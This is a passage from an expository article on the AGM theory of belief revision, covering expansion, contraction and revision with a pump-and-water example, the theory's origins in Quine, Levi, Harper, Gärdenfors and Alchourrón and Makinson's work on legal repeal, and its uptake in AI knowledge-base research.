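# Belief revision: the AGM theory, its philosophical origins and its use in updating knowledge bases

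## The problem: which beliefs to give up

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information arrives, especially when that information contradicts something it already believes. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists all work on it. Philosophers usually take the reasoner to be a person or a scientific community, while computer scientists more often take it to be a program that has to correct its stored data. Most of these researchers start from the AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

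A small case shows the difficulty. A controller, who could be a person or a piece of software, looks after a pump and a pipe. It believes that the pump is on (call this sentence p) and that water is flowing (q). Then a reliable message arrives: the pump is off, and has been off all along. (Had somebody just switched the pump off, the old belief would have been true until a moment ago. Changes of that kind go by the name of update, and they follow different rules.)

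The controller's two beliefs and the news cannot all be true, so the controller must give up p. Whether it should also give up q depends on why it believed q. If it read a flow meter, it still has good reason to believe that water is flowing, perhaps downhill from a tank. If it concluded that water was flowing only because it thought the pump was on, the belief has lost its support. Logic alone does not determine whether to keep q, because "the pump is off" is consistent with both "water is flowing" and "water is not flowing", meaning that it can be true together with either one.

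### Sentences, consequences and worlds

AGM represents beliefs as sentences of a formal language, and treats the language as the set of all its sentences. The controller's language consists of two atomic sentences, p and q, and every sentence one can build from them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔). Sentences leave out much about belief, such as how confident somebody is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defends them as the best general-purpose representation available.

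The logic enters through an operation written Cn, for consequence. Given any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from A. Besides agreeing with ordinary logic on "not", "and" and the rest, the operation meets three conditions:

- Inclusion: every sentence in A is also in Cn(A).
- Monotony: if B contains everything in A, then Cn(B) contains everything in Cn(A).
- Iteration: Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A), so drawing consequences a second time yields nothing new.

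Deduction is monotonic, which means that extra premises never cancel a conclusion. A reasoner who only deduces will therefore never take anything back, so giving up a belief requires a separate operation.

A belief set, written K, is a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences: K = Cn(K). The controller's belief set is Cn({p, q}). It contains p, q and infinitely many other sentences, such as "the pump is on or water is flowing" and "if water is flowing, the pump is on", though many of these are rewordings of one another. If logically equivalent sentences count as one, the controller's language has sixteen sentences and K contains eight of them: p, q, p∧q, p∨q, p→q, q→p, p↔q and the tautology. A belief base, written A, is the shorter list of sentences that the reasoner holds independently, not merely because they follow from others. Here it is perhaps just {p, q}. Two bases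 with the same consequences can still change differently when new information arrives.

We can also describe the same beliefs using worlds, which are often easier to picture. A world is a complete assignment of true or false to every atomic sentence. With two atoms there are four worlds: pq (pump on, water flowing), p¬q (pump on, no water), ¬pq and ¬p¬q. Each belief set corresponds to the worlds in which all its sentences are true, and we can recover the belief set by collecting every sentence true in all of those worlds. The more a reasoner believes, the fewer worlds remain. The controller's K allows only pq. A controller who believed only that the pump is on would allow pq and p¬q, and one with no opinion about either matter would allow all four.

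### Three ways to change a belief set

AGM has three operations. Each takes a belief set and any sentence p, and returns a new belief set.

- Expansion, K+p, adds p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing: K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K÷p, gives up p without coming to believe that p is false.
- Revision, K*p, accepts p and removes whatever is necessary to keep the beliefs consistent.

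Expansion is enough when the new information is consistent with existing beliefs. Suppose the controller believes only that the pump is on and then learns that water is flowing. Of the two worlds it considered possible, pq and p¬q, it rules out the second. In general, expansion keeps only the worlds already considered possible in which the new sentence is true.

Now expand the original K, whose only world is pq, by the new information ¬p. The pump is on in that world, so no worlds remain. Every sentence is trivially true in all members of an empty set of worlds, so the controller believes everything. The same result can be derived in steps. "The pump is on" implies "the pump is on or the moon is made of cheese", which together with "the pump is off" implies "the moon is made of cheese". Any other sentence can be derived in the same way.

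Worse, there is only one inconsistent belief set, the entire language. Once two reasoners have both expanded into contradiction, their beliefs are identical, whatever they believed before, and they cannot recover their earlier beliefs from the result. Gärdenfors calls this condition "epistemic hell". Olsson (2006) explains in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* why there seems to be no reasoned way out. A reasoner would have to start from what they now believe, and beliefs that rule out everything and nothing are useless for any inquiry, including one into how to remove the contradiction.

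So the controller has to remove something before, or while, it accepts the news. Removing p alone is not enough, because K also contains q and "if water is flowing, the pump is on", which together imply p. The controller has to drop at least one of these as well, so even removing a single belief raises the original question about the water again.

### What postulates and representation theorems are for

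AGM also starts from postulates, conditions that every rational operation of change must meet, however it works internally. For example, two postulates for revision require that the reasoner end up believing the new information, and that its beliefs be consistent unless the new information is itself a contradiction. If AGM instead prescribed a single procedure, a critic could fairly ask why anyone should follow it rather than another. Postulates are easy to debate one at a time, and they leave room for reasoners who would answer the question about the water differently.

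A list of postulates may also allow operations that nobody intended, and it doesn't specify how to carry out a change. A representation theorem addresses these weaknesses by showing that the operations that satisfy the postulates are exactly those that can be built in a given way. An argument for the postulates is then also an argument for the construction, and a bad result from the construction counts against at least one postulate. Makinson compares these theorems to the completeness theorems of elementary logic, which connect what can be derived by rules with what is true in every model. He writes that the two kinds serve a similar purpose, though some difference between them seems to remain.

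### Minimal change, and the measure it lacks

Both the postulates and the constructions are supposed to follow the principle that a reasoner should change their beliefs no more than new information requires. Information is hard to obtain, so a reasoner should not discard it unnecessarily. Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, calls working out what counts as a minimal change the core project of the field.

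Following the maxim alone would mean ignoring the news, since that requires no change. The maxim therefore applies only to outcomes in which the reasoner accepts the news and its beliefs are consistent and include all their logical consequences. For the controller, there are exactly three such outcomes. In all of them it believes that the pump is off, and it can also believe that water is flowing, believe that water is not flowing, or have no belief about the water. The remaining question is which of the three is closest to its original beliefs.

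The obvious method is to compare each outcome with the old belief set and see which sentences have gone and which are new. Counting equivalent sentences as one, as before, the comparison runs like this:

| Beliefs after the news | Worlds allowed | Old beliefs lost (of 8) | New beliefs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump off, water flowing | ¬pq | 4 | 4 |
| Pump off, water not flowing | ¬p¬q | 4 | 4 |
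| Pump off, no view on the water | ¬pq, ¬p¬q | 6 | 2 |

Each outcome alters eight sentences, so counting gives a three-way tie. Comparing which sentences change doesn't break the tie either, because no outcome's changes include all of another's. Rott proves in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that this is true whenever the news contradicts a consistent belief set, however large the language. The first two rows illustrate his argument. The first outcome contains q and the second does not. The controller initially believed p∨q, "the pump is on or water is flowing", because it believed p. The first outcome keeps this sentence, but the second has to drop it, because p∨q together with "the pump is off" would bring back q. The first outcome also adds ¬p∧q, "the pump is off and water is flowing", which the controller did not believe before, and the second does not. So each outcome makes a change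 that the other avoids, and two such sentences can be constructed for any pair of rivals.

Ranking losses above gains, or gains above losses, does not work well. If only losses count, the third outcome is ruled out, because a controller with no view on the water could always save one more old belief by adopting a view. Adding q saves p∨q, and adding ¬q saves q→p. The same holds for every question the reasoner has left open, so a reasoner that minimised its losses would have an opinion about everything after a single surprise. If only gains count, the best outcome is always to believe only the news and its consequences, and to forget every independent belief. Rott calls such a revision amnesic. Schulte finds that losses and gains generally trade off against each other, except where the reasoner's beliefs already imply the news.

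The first two outcomes each lose four beliefs. The controller either keeps believing that water is flowing and gives up "water is flowing if and only if the pump is on", or keeps that connection and gives up the belief that water is flowing. The sensible choice depends on whether it has better reason to trust the meter reading or its understanding of how the pipe works, which logic applied to p, q and ¬p cannot determine. Schulte reports that nobody has found a generally satisfactory measure of distance between belief sets, and he allows that equally rational reasoners might use different ones. According to *Reason maintenance and belief revision*, AGM responded by stating axioms for what conservative change has in common under any measure, and left the measure open. In the constructions, the reasoner supplies the measure as a ranking, either of worlds by plausibility or of sentences by how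 reluctant it would be to give them up.

Rott thinks that even this overstates the role of minimal change. On his reading, the AGM postulates for revision don't limit how many old beliefs a reasoner may lose when new information contradicts them, and amnesic revision satisfies the postulates. Defenders can answer that the representation theorems show that every well-behaved revision has a ranking of worlds behind it, and that the reasoner moves to the nearest worlds under that ranking. Rott replies that the ranking may be only a technical device, since one could formally reverse it and speak of the farthest worlds. He seems to be right that the postulates permit amnesia. A weaker maxim survives, that a reasoner should lose no more beliefs than its own ranking requires, but its force depends on whether the ranking reflects anything worth respecting.

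### Believing everything that follows

All of this assumes what is usually called logical omniscience, that a reasoner believes every consequence of its beliefs. No one does. A belief set contains theorems that no one has proved, and infinitely many sentences such as "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* or Dickens did", which a person believes, if at all, only because they believe the first half. The usual justification for the assumption is that it makes the mathematics manageable.

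The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a better defence in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi 1999). He argues that a belief set records what somebody is committed to believing, which is more than what that person has worked out. In his example, Jones believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, although he may not have thought of it. When he later realises this, his commitments do not change; he only fulfils them better. People fall short of their commitments through poor memory, limited powers of calculation or emotional upset, and Levi holds that they then have an obligation to do something about it, much as they do with an unkept promise.

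On this reading, the theory sets a standard for reasoners rather than describing them. Levi likens it to comparative statics in economics, which compares equilibria without tracing the path between them. K is the state the controller would be in if it had thought everything through, and K*¬p is the state it should move towards after learning ¬p. The theory does not cover how the controller gets there or how long it takes.

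Olsson, who is broadly sympathetic, argues that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to believe accordingly. A philosopher who regards belief as an involuntary response to stimulation will deny that it does, and Levi assumes part of what he needs to prove to such a philosopher when he draws his distinction. The problem is smaller for a knowledge base, the store of sentences from which an AI system draws its conclusions. Nobody expects the system to have derived every consequence in advance, and its designers can ensure that its answers follow from the stored sentences.

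Closure has another drawback, which Levi's defence does not address. Once K contains all its consequences, nothing in it distinguishes a sentence that the controller read off a meter from one that it inferred, and we needed to know which kind q was. A theory of belief sets has to restore this information through the ranking, whereas a theory of belief bases is meant to preserve it.

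## Where the theory came from and how AI took it up

Philosophers had discussed the controller's problem in general terms long before anyone wrote postulates for it. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine argued that we test our beliefs about the world against observation as a body rather than one at a time. When a prediction fails, a reasoner can therefore restore agreement with observation in more than one way, and can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. In practice, people give up some beliefs more readily than others. Someone who expected brick houses on Elm Street and finds none will change their mind about the houses rather than about physics.

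AGM keeps much of Quine's view. He wanted reasoners to disturb their beliefs as little as they could, and he noted that they are more reluctant to give up some beliefs than others. AGM's rankings record those differences. Quine gave no rules for choosing which beliefs to give up, and he thought that in an extreme case a reasoner might give up even a law of logic. AGM excludes that because its consequence operation, Cn, stays fixed while the beliefs change, so every belief set contains every tautology. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, look further back, to the pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James, but they add that the systematic treatment of minimal change came much later.

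### Levi, Harper and Gärdenfors

Isaac Levi asked when a reasoner may change its beliefs at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his studies in the 1970s posed many of the problems the field has worked on since and supplied much of its formal framework. Levi started from the idea that a person's full beliefs determine what that person can take seriously as a possibility. If the controller is certain that the pump is on, it sees no risk of error and has no motive to check, so it is unclear why it would ever give the belief up.

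In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), Levi recognised two situations in which a reasoner may give up beliefs. In the first, a routine that the reasoner trusts, such as reading a gauge, yields a sentence that contradicts its beliefs, and it has to remove the inconsistency. In the second, a rival theory looks interesting enough to consider, and the reasoner suspends judgement to avoid begging the question against it. In both situations, it should choose what to give up according to the value of the information it would lose.

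Levi also held that nobody can reasonably go straight from believing p to believing ¬p. As long as they believe p, adding ¬p means adding something they consider false. They have to give up p first, and can accept ¬p only from that neutral position. The corresponding formula, K\*¬p = (K÷p)+¬p, is now called the Levi identity.

William Harper came to the problem through probability. On the standard Bayesian account, a reasoner who learns something raises its probability to 1, and later uses of the same rule cannot lower it. Harper wanted a way to take evidence back. In *Rational Conceptual Change* (1977) he proposed that a reasoner who gives up p should keep exactly those present beliefs that they would still hold if they came to accept ¬p, or K÷p = K ∩ K\*¬p. Suppose the controller trusts its flow meter, so that on hearing that the pump is off it would still believe that water is flowing.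 The beliefs it holds now and would still hold then include q but neither p nor ¬p, so giving up p leaves it sure about the water and undecided about the pump. Harper's rule defines contraction in terms of revision, the reverse of Levi's definition, so theorists had to decide which operation to treat as basic.

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher at Lund in Sweden, came to belief revision through two other topics, one of which was explanation. Explaining an event means, roughly, making it less surprising, but people usually ask for explanations of things they already know, which can no longer surprise them. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (1980), Gärdenfors proposed judging an explanation from a state in which the reasoner does not know of the event but which is otherwise as close as possible to the reasoner's present state. "The pump is on" explains why water is flowing to the extent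 that it would lead the controller to expect water if the controller did not already know about it. Applying this test requires a method for removing q, "water is flowing", from the controller's beliefs.

His other topic was conditional sentences, such as "if the pump were off, no water would flow". The leading accounts analysed these by comparing possible worlds. According to Carnota and Rodríguez, in *Carlos Alchourrón y la inteligencia artificial* (2006), Gärdenfors wanted a logic of conditionals that didn't assume such worlds exist. He used Frank Ramsey's idea that people accept a conditional when they would accept its second half after revising their beliefs to include its first half. In a paper he presented in Helsinki in 1977 and in several later ones, he listed conditions that a rational revision should meet. With small changes, these became the core of the AGM postulates.

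### What a repeal removes

Another line of work behind the theory began in law. Carlos Alchourrón, a philosopher of law at the University of Buenos Aires, had taught himself most of his logic. As a student in the early 1950s he discovered deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and he later wrote *Normative Systems* (1971) with his colleague Eugenio Bulygin, which brought them both international notice. In the early 1970s they turned to derogation, the legal term for repeal. Legal writers had usually assumed that an authority can delete a norm and leave the rest of the code unchanged. Alchourrón and Bulygin asked what a repeal removes when the norm also follows from norms that the authority has left in place.

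Take a waterworks code with three rules:

1. Anyone who runs a pump counts as a water supplier.
2. Every water supplier must pay an annual fee.
3. Anyone who runs a pump must pay the annual fee.

The council repeals rule 3. Pump operators still owe the fee, because rules 1 and 2 together impose it. To give the repeal any effect, the council's lawyers also have to remove at least part of rule 1 or rule 2, neither of which the council mentioned.

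| Rules that remain | Position after the repeal |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 only | Pump operators are still suppliers, but no supplier owes the fee |
| Rule 2 only | Suppliers owe the fee, but running a pump does not make anyone a supplier |
| Neither | Nobody owes the fee, and the code no longer classifies pump operators |

If the lawyers keep rule 1, the council loses the fees of every supplier in town. If they keep rule 2, pump operators also escape any other duty the law places on suppliers, such as a yearly inspection. Neither the council's decision nor logic determines which rule to keep. Removing both treats them equally but takes away more than the repeal requires.

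A better option is to keep rule 1 and replace rule 2 with "every water supplier who does not run a pump must pay the annual fee". This weaker rule adds nothing to the code, since it follows from rule 2, and pump operators no longer owe the fee. Lawyers who only cross out rules in the list will not find this option, because the weaker rule is not in the list. They can find it if they first write out everything that the three rules imply. So the outcome of a repeal depends partly on whether one takes the code to be the list of enacted sentences or everything that follows from them.

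The example assumes that rules can imply one another. This is not obvious, because implication is usually defined in terms of truth, and rules are neither true nor false. Alchourrón and Antonio Martino agreed in 1988 that rules have no truth values but argued that logic can treat them as if they did.

New legislation raises the same difficulty as repeal. In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) imagine a legal code in which Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and the federal administration must be located in the capital. The legislature then enacts that the administration must be located in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule conflicts with the two old rules together, but with neither alone. A judge could drop either old rule or both. Keeping only the rule that Brasilia is the capital may give odd results if, for instance, the capital's budget pays for housing the administration.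 Keeping only the rule that the administration must be in the capital leaves Rio as the only possible capital without naming it as the capital. Dropping both leaves the country without a legally defined capital.

Lawyers have maxims for such conflicts: higher law beats lower law, later law beats earlier law, and more specific rules beat more general ones. The maxim about higher law takes precedence over the other two, but no fixed rule settles a conflict in which the later rule is also the more general one. Maranhão and colleagues describe a new statute that lets the operator of a federal road exploit its margins commercially, and an older rule that lets electricity companies use road margins for their lines. The electricity rule is arguably more specific, but one could also argue that the statute is, since it concerns roads in particular.

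### The making of the 1985 paper

David Makinson, an Australian logician then teaching in Beirut, met Alchourrón in the late 1960s. While on holiday in Argentina with his wife's relatives, he gave a talk on deontic logic to an audience he assumed knew nothing about it, but Alchourrón's comments afterwards proved him wrong. When Alchourrón raised the question of derogation, Makinson replied that having several possible outcomes was "just an unfortunate fact of life" and that logic could not decide between them. He was right that it could not decide, but over the years the two men came to think that logic could still usefully describe all the possible repeals and state principles that each of them should satisfy.

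They made their first attempt in *Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic* (1981). They called the largest parts of a code that do not imply the repealed norm its remainders. In the waterworks code, if we work with the listed rules only, the remainders are the set containing rule 1 and the set containing rule 2. They then assumed a partial ordering of the norms, as in law, where a statute outranks a local order, and used it to rank sets of norms. If rule 2 comes from a statute and rule 1 from a local order, the lawyers should keep rule 2. If the rules have equal rank, the ordering does not decide between them, and much of the paper concerns the conditions under which it leaves a single remainder.

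The paper also dealt with codes that yield contradictory verdicts when certain facts arise. In an example Alchourrón used later, judges must punish killers and must not punish minors, and then a minor kills someone. At the end, the authors suggested uses outside the law, including a computer system that has accidentally taken in inconsistent data and must keep working while somebody repairs the fault. They had ordinary data processing in mind and, according to Carnota and Rodríguez, did not suspect that they would soon be involved with AI.

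While that paper was in press, Alchourrón and Makinson realised that nothing in their method depended on the sentences being norms. *On the Logic of Theory Change: Contraction Functions and Their Associated Revision Functions*, published in the Swedish journal *Theoria* in 1982, renamed "derogation" "contraction" and replaced the code with any set of sentences. They tried two definitions of contraction. The first keeps only what all the remainders have in common, and a reasoner who uses it to revise beliefs ends up with only the new information and its consequences. The second picks a single remainder, and the reasoner ends up with an opinion on everything, even if its beliefs were incomplete before. These are the same two failures that came from counting only gained beliefs or only lost ones.

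While working on the 1982 paper, they came across Gärdenfors's articles and saw that he was studying the same formal problem. They sent the paper to *Theoria* because he was then its editor. In their introduction they compared the two approaches. Gärdenfors wrote down conditions and asked what followed from them, whereas they defined operations explicitly and then checked which conditions those operations met. Contraction to a single remainder met most of his conditions.

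Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson wrote the 1985 paper by letter, between Buenos Aires, Beirut, Lund and Paris. Gärdenfors contributed the postulates. He had treated revision as the basic operation, with little interest in contraction, and he had no construction to show which revisions satisfied his list. The idea of remainders came from Alchourrón and Makinson. Together, the three let a reasoner select one, some or all of the remainders and keep what the selected ones share. They proved that the operations of this kind are exactly those that satisfy Gärdenfors's basic postulates for contraction, and they proved a corresponding theorem for his full list. They still had to choose whether to define revision in terms of contraction, as Levi did, or contraction in terms of revision, as Harper did. Makinson recalls that they settled on contraction as basic "more or less by a vote of two to one".

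Alchourrón valued the result because two approaches with independent intuitive support had turned out to coincide. However, the approaches were not completely independent. He and Makinson widened their construction after reading Gärdenfors's postulates, and the wider construction is the one that fits them. This history does not affect the theorem. The agreement still supports the postulates, but less strongly than if the two sides had worked independently.

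Afterwards the three worked in pairs. Alchourrón and Makinson developed a method that compares individual sentences instead of whole remainders, an approach Alchourrón thought more realistic. It appeared in *Studia Logica*, a journal that few computer scientists read, and had little effect on AI. Gärdenfors and Makinson worked on epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of sentences by how reluctantly a reasoner gives them up, and AI researchers first learned the theory in that form. All three were in the same room only once, at a workshop in Konstanz in October 1989.

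### What AI was missing

AI researchers had been writing programs that changed stored beliefs for years. Almeida and Casals point to a 1980 bibliography by Jon Doyle and Philip London that already listed about 250 papers on belief revision. Some programs recorded the reasons for each stored sentence, so that they could withdraw a conclusion along with its support. Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 was the best known. From 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi studied databases in which some sentences have priority over others. The field lacked a standard of correctness that did not depend on one program's design. If two systems held the same information, received the same contradictory message and then gave different answers, nobody could say whether one was wrong or both were acceptable.

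Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, addressed a wider version of this trouble in August 1980, in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He thought the field was struggling with how to represent knowledge. Researchers credited the choice of representation with almost magical powers. Many had also turned against logic altogether, because general-purpose theorem provers, which had raised great hopes after 1965, could neither prove hard theorems nor plan a robot's actions. A recent survey of researchers had found no agreement on any substantial question, and one respondent called the standard practice of representing knowledge "the scandal of AI".

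Newell's remedy built on the way engineers describe computers in levels. A programmer can write and understand a program without thinking about circuits, and an electrical engineer can understand the circuits without knowing the program. Newell proposed another level above the program, the knowledge level. A description at that level gives only the system's knowledge and goals, from which an observer can predict that it will choose the actions that, given its knowledge, best serve those goals. Data structures belong to the symbol level underneath. If one controller stores "the pump is on" and "water is flowing" as two sentences, and another stores them as a row in a table of readings, the two controllers are the same at the knowledge level.

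This gave logic a new role. Logic was only one format among several for storing knowledge, and often a slow one, but Newell thought it indispensable for stating exactly what a system knows, however the system stored that knowledge. He also said that a knowledge-level description would often not be enough to predict what a system does.

AGM fits Newell's scheme closely, though Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson did not have him in mind. A belief set is infinite, so no one would try to store it, but it describes what a system is in a position to know, which is what Newell wanted. The postulates specify how that knowledge should change, but not how to store it. They also leave some changes open, such as whether the controller should keep its belief about the water.

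Newell's address did not deal with contradictory information, and the researchers who followed him at first avoided the subject. In 1984 Hector Levesque defined an operation for adding a new sentence to a knowledge base, but only when the sentence was consistent with what the knowledge base already contained. Joseph Halpern opened the first conference on Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning about Knowledge (TARK), in March 1986, with a survey of the area. He noted that most researchers had assumed consistent messages, and that designers of knowledge bases would at some point have to deal with inconsistent ones. He called the subject a "can of worms" and did not pursue it.

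### How AGM reached AI, 1986 to 1991

Levesque was the first AI author to cite the 1985 paper, in a survey of 1986, but he listed it without comment and nothing came of it. The first contact that led to work was in Australia. Norman Foo and Anand Rao, in Sydney, were trying to work out how a program should change its beliefs when it finds some of them mistaken. On a visit to Auckland they met the philosopher Krister Segerberg, who told them about a book Gärdenfors was writing. Gärdenfors was in Canberra in the autumn of 1986, and they invited him to give a talk. Foo told Carnota and Rodríguez that the draft chapters of the book, *Knowledge in Flux* (1988), were "eye-openers". He directed his group towards belief revision for the next decade. In 1989 he and Rao published a logic that covered both belief revision and reasoning about the effects of actions, and he says they also wrote the first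 implementation of a form of AGM revision in the programming language Prolog.

AGM was formally introduced to AI at the second TARK conference, in Pacific Grove, California, in March 1988. The organisers accepted 22 of 108 submissions, including *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* by Gärdenfors and Makinson. The attendees included Halpern, Levesque, Doyle, Fagin, Vardi and Raymond Reiter, all leading researchers in knowledge representation. Only one other paper there cited AGM, a game theory paper by Cristina Bicchieri, who had heard of AGM from Levi.

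Mukesh Dalal's paper at the AAAI conference that August was the first in AI to discuss AGM in any detail. He had designed his method for revising a finite knowledge base before he knew of the theory. His informal principles included keeping the new information, staying consistent, preserving as much old knowledge as possible, and making the result independent of how the knowledge base is worded. After an anonymous reviewer pointed out the connection, Dalal checked his method and found that it satisfied all the AGM postulates. Ken Satoh, working in Japan on a different method, also learned of AGM from an anonymous reviewer in 1988. His method satisfied most but not all of the postulates.

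Bernhard Nebel heard about belief revision in 1987 or 1988, when his thesis supervisor mentioned the doctoral work of the philosopher Hans Rott. The existing techniques in computer science struck him as "more pragmatic and ad hoc", and in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision* (1989) he tried to connect them with the theory. He started from a finite list of sentences and treated them as more important than sentences that merely follow from them. He showed that contracting the list then amounts to an AGM contraction of its consequences, except that one of the supplementary postulates fails because his way of selecting remainders does not come from a transitive preference.

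Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon learned of AGM through the 1988 conference. Katsuno was visiting Toronto that September when Reiter gave the two of them copies of the Gärdenfors–Makinson paper and a report by Dalal. In 1989 they proved that, for finite propositional knowledge bases, a revision satisfies the AGM postulates exactly when it moves to the closest worlds under a suitable ordering. They used such orderings to compare existing methods, including Dalal's and Satoh's, which let researchers see where the methods differed without running them.

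Almeida and Casals group Dalal, Satoh, and Katsuno and Mendelzon with earlier authors whose models depended on a particular representation. That seems wrong, at least for Dalal, who defined revision in terms of possible worlds to avoid such dependence.

Carnota and Rodríguez conclude that AGM won acceptance in AI quickly, because the field was ready for it. Their account depends heavily on what the participants remembered almost twenty years later. It also appeared in a journal issue in memory of Alchourrón, and Rodríguez counts himself among his followers. The recollections fit together well, however, and the published papers support them on the main points. The word "quickly" needs some qualification. Carnota and Rodríguez collected nearly a thousand publications that cite the 1985 paper, leaving out the authors' own, and sorted them by field. Grouped into periods, their yearly figures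 come to this:

| Period | Philosophy and logic | AI and computer science |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1991 | 31 | 15 |
| 1992–1997 | 71 | 168 |
| 1998–2003 | 166 | 299 |
| 2004 to part of 2006 | 74 | 174 |

The early counts are incomplete and omit even Rao and Foo's paper. Still, it appears that a few well-placed researchers adopted AGM between 1988 and 1991 and that most of AI's use of it came later.

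### One problem or two

AI owed very little of the problem itself to philosophy, because programmers had to deal with contradictory data regardless of what Quine or other philosophers had written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the subject as growing out of two research traditions that converged. The best evidence is that Dalal and Satoh each reached principles close to AGM's before hearing of it, which suggests that the principles come fairly naturally to anyone who thinks about the task in general terms. Philosophy also had more than one starting point, since Alchourrón began from the repeal of laws and Gärdenfors from conditionals, without knowing of each other's work.

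AI owes more to philosophy for its standard of correctness. Before AGM, AI had methods and some informal principles, but no set of postulates with a proof of which operations satisfy them. Nebel remembers belief revision as an interesting operation that databases lacked. The postulates and the proof came from philosophical logic, mostly through people with ties to both fields. Dalal's adviser, Alex Borgida, remembers learning of the connection from David Israel, a philosopher who had moved into AI.

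The two problems also differed slightly. Nebel, following Gärdenfors, noted that a belief set cannot show which beliefs are reasons for others, whereas truth maintenance systems were built to record this. At Konstanz the AI researcher Gerhard Brewka stressed the difference between logically closed belief sets and the finite bases that AI has to work with. Doyle and London had defined belief revision in 1980 as changing beliefs "to reflect perceived changes in the environment or acquisition of new information". The AGM theory covered only the acquisition of new information. Changes in the environment call for update, and in 1991 Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that update needs its own postulates.

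## Removing a belief: contraction

Suppose the controller learns that the pump's indicator light is unreliable. It should stop believing that the pump is on, but it should not start believing that the pump is off, because it has no evidence for that. Contraction, written K÷p, models this change. Levi's definition of revision begins with a contraction, so a faulty contraction can produce a faulty revision.

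### Six basic postulates and two about conjunctions

In the postulates, K is any belief set, and p and q are any two sentences, not just the ones about the pump and the water. The six basic postulates are:

- Closure: K÷p = Cn(K÷p). The result is again a belief set.
- Success: if p is not a tautology, then p ∉ K÷p. The reasoner no longer believes p. Tautologies are exempt because every belief set contains them.
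- Inclusion: K÷p ⊆ K. The reasoner gains no new beliefs.
- Vacuity: if p ∉ K, then K÷p = K. A reasoner that does not believe p has nothing to remove.
- Extensionality: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K÷p = K÷q. The wording of a sentence makes no difference.
- Recovery: K ⊆ (K÷p)+p. If the reasoner gives up p and then adds it back, it regains every original belief.

Success and inclusion have both been criticized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a reasoner may refuse to give up some beliefs that are not tautologies, contrary to success. It also notes that people usually stop believing something because they have learned something else, which arguably belongs in the result. Inclusion, for instance, keeps the controller's new belief that the light is unreliable out of K÷p. A defender can reply that the controller may add it in a separate step.

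Recovery is the only one of the six postulates that limits how much a reasoner loses when it gives up a belief. *Revising the AGM Postulates* (Fermé 1999) shows this with an operation that leaves K unchanged if p is not in it and otherwise removes everything except the tautologies. A controller that worked this way would respond to a faulty light by discarding its beliefs about the water, the pipe and everything else. The operation satisfies the other five postulates but violates recovery, because adding p back does not restore q.

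Two supplementary postulates deal with giving up a conjunction, which requires giving up at least one of its parts.

- Conjunctive overlap: (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p∧q). A belief that survives giving up p, and also survives giving up q, survives giving up "p and q".
- Conjunctive inclusion: if p ∉ K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p. If giving up "p and q" costs the reasoner p, then whatever it keeps in that case it also keeps when it gives up p alone.

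Given the six basic postulates, these two are equivalent to the condition that K÷(p∧q) is K÷p, K÷q, or their intersection. Suppose the controller is told that its two readings cannot both be right. If it trusts the flow meter more than the light, it gives up p and keeps q, as it would if it had to give up p alone. If it trusts them equally, it keeps only p∨q, the belief that at least one reading is right.

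The supplementary postulates exclude reasoners whose choices do not fit together. For example, a controller might respond to doubt about p∧q by giving up p and keeping q, but respond to doubt about p alone by giving up q as well and keeping only "p if and only if q". Each response satisfies the six basic postulates, but together they violate conjunctive inclusion, because the controller drops q when only p is in doubt, even though it kept q when it could have given up either.

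### Remainders and selection functions

Satisfying the postulates still leaves the controller to decide what to keep. To stop believing p, it must drop two of the eight sentences in its belief set K = Cn({p, q}), namely p and p∧q, since each implies p. The tautology and p→q can stay, since neither ever helps to derive p. The other four sentences cause the difficulty, because either of q and p∨q, combined with either of q→p and p↔q, implies p. So the controller must drop both members of one pair, which leaves it with one of two sets:

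- q, p∨q, p→q and the tautology, which together are Cn({q});
- p↔q, p→q, q→p and the tautology, which together are Cn({p↔q}).

These are the remainders of K by p. As in the waterworks code, neither implies the sentence to be removed, but either would if any other sentence of K were added to it. Logicians write K⊥p for the set of all remainders.

A selection function, γ, picks the remainders that the reasoner considers most worth keeping, and must pick at least one if any exist. Partial meet contraction then keeps the beliefs that all the selected remainders share: K÷p = ∩γ(K⊥p). K stays as it is if p is a tautology, because there are no remainders, or if K does not contain p, because the only remainder is K itself.

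The construction has two extreme cases. Maxichoice contraction always selects exactly one remainder, and full meet contraction always selects all of them. In the pump example these are the only possibilities:

| Remainders selected | Beliefs kept (besides the tautology) | If the controller then learns ¬p | If it then learns p after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with q | q, p∨q, p→q | Pump off, water flowing | All of K returns |
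| The one with p↔q | p↔q, p→q, q→p | Pump off, water not flowing | All of K returns |
| Both | p→q | Pump off, no view on the water | All of K returns |

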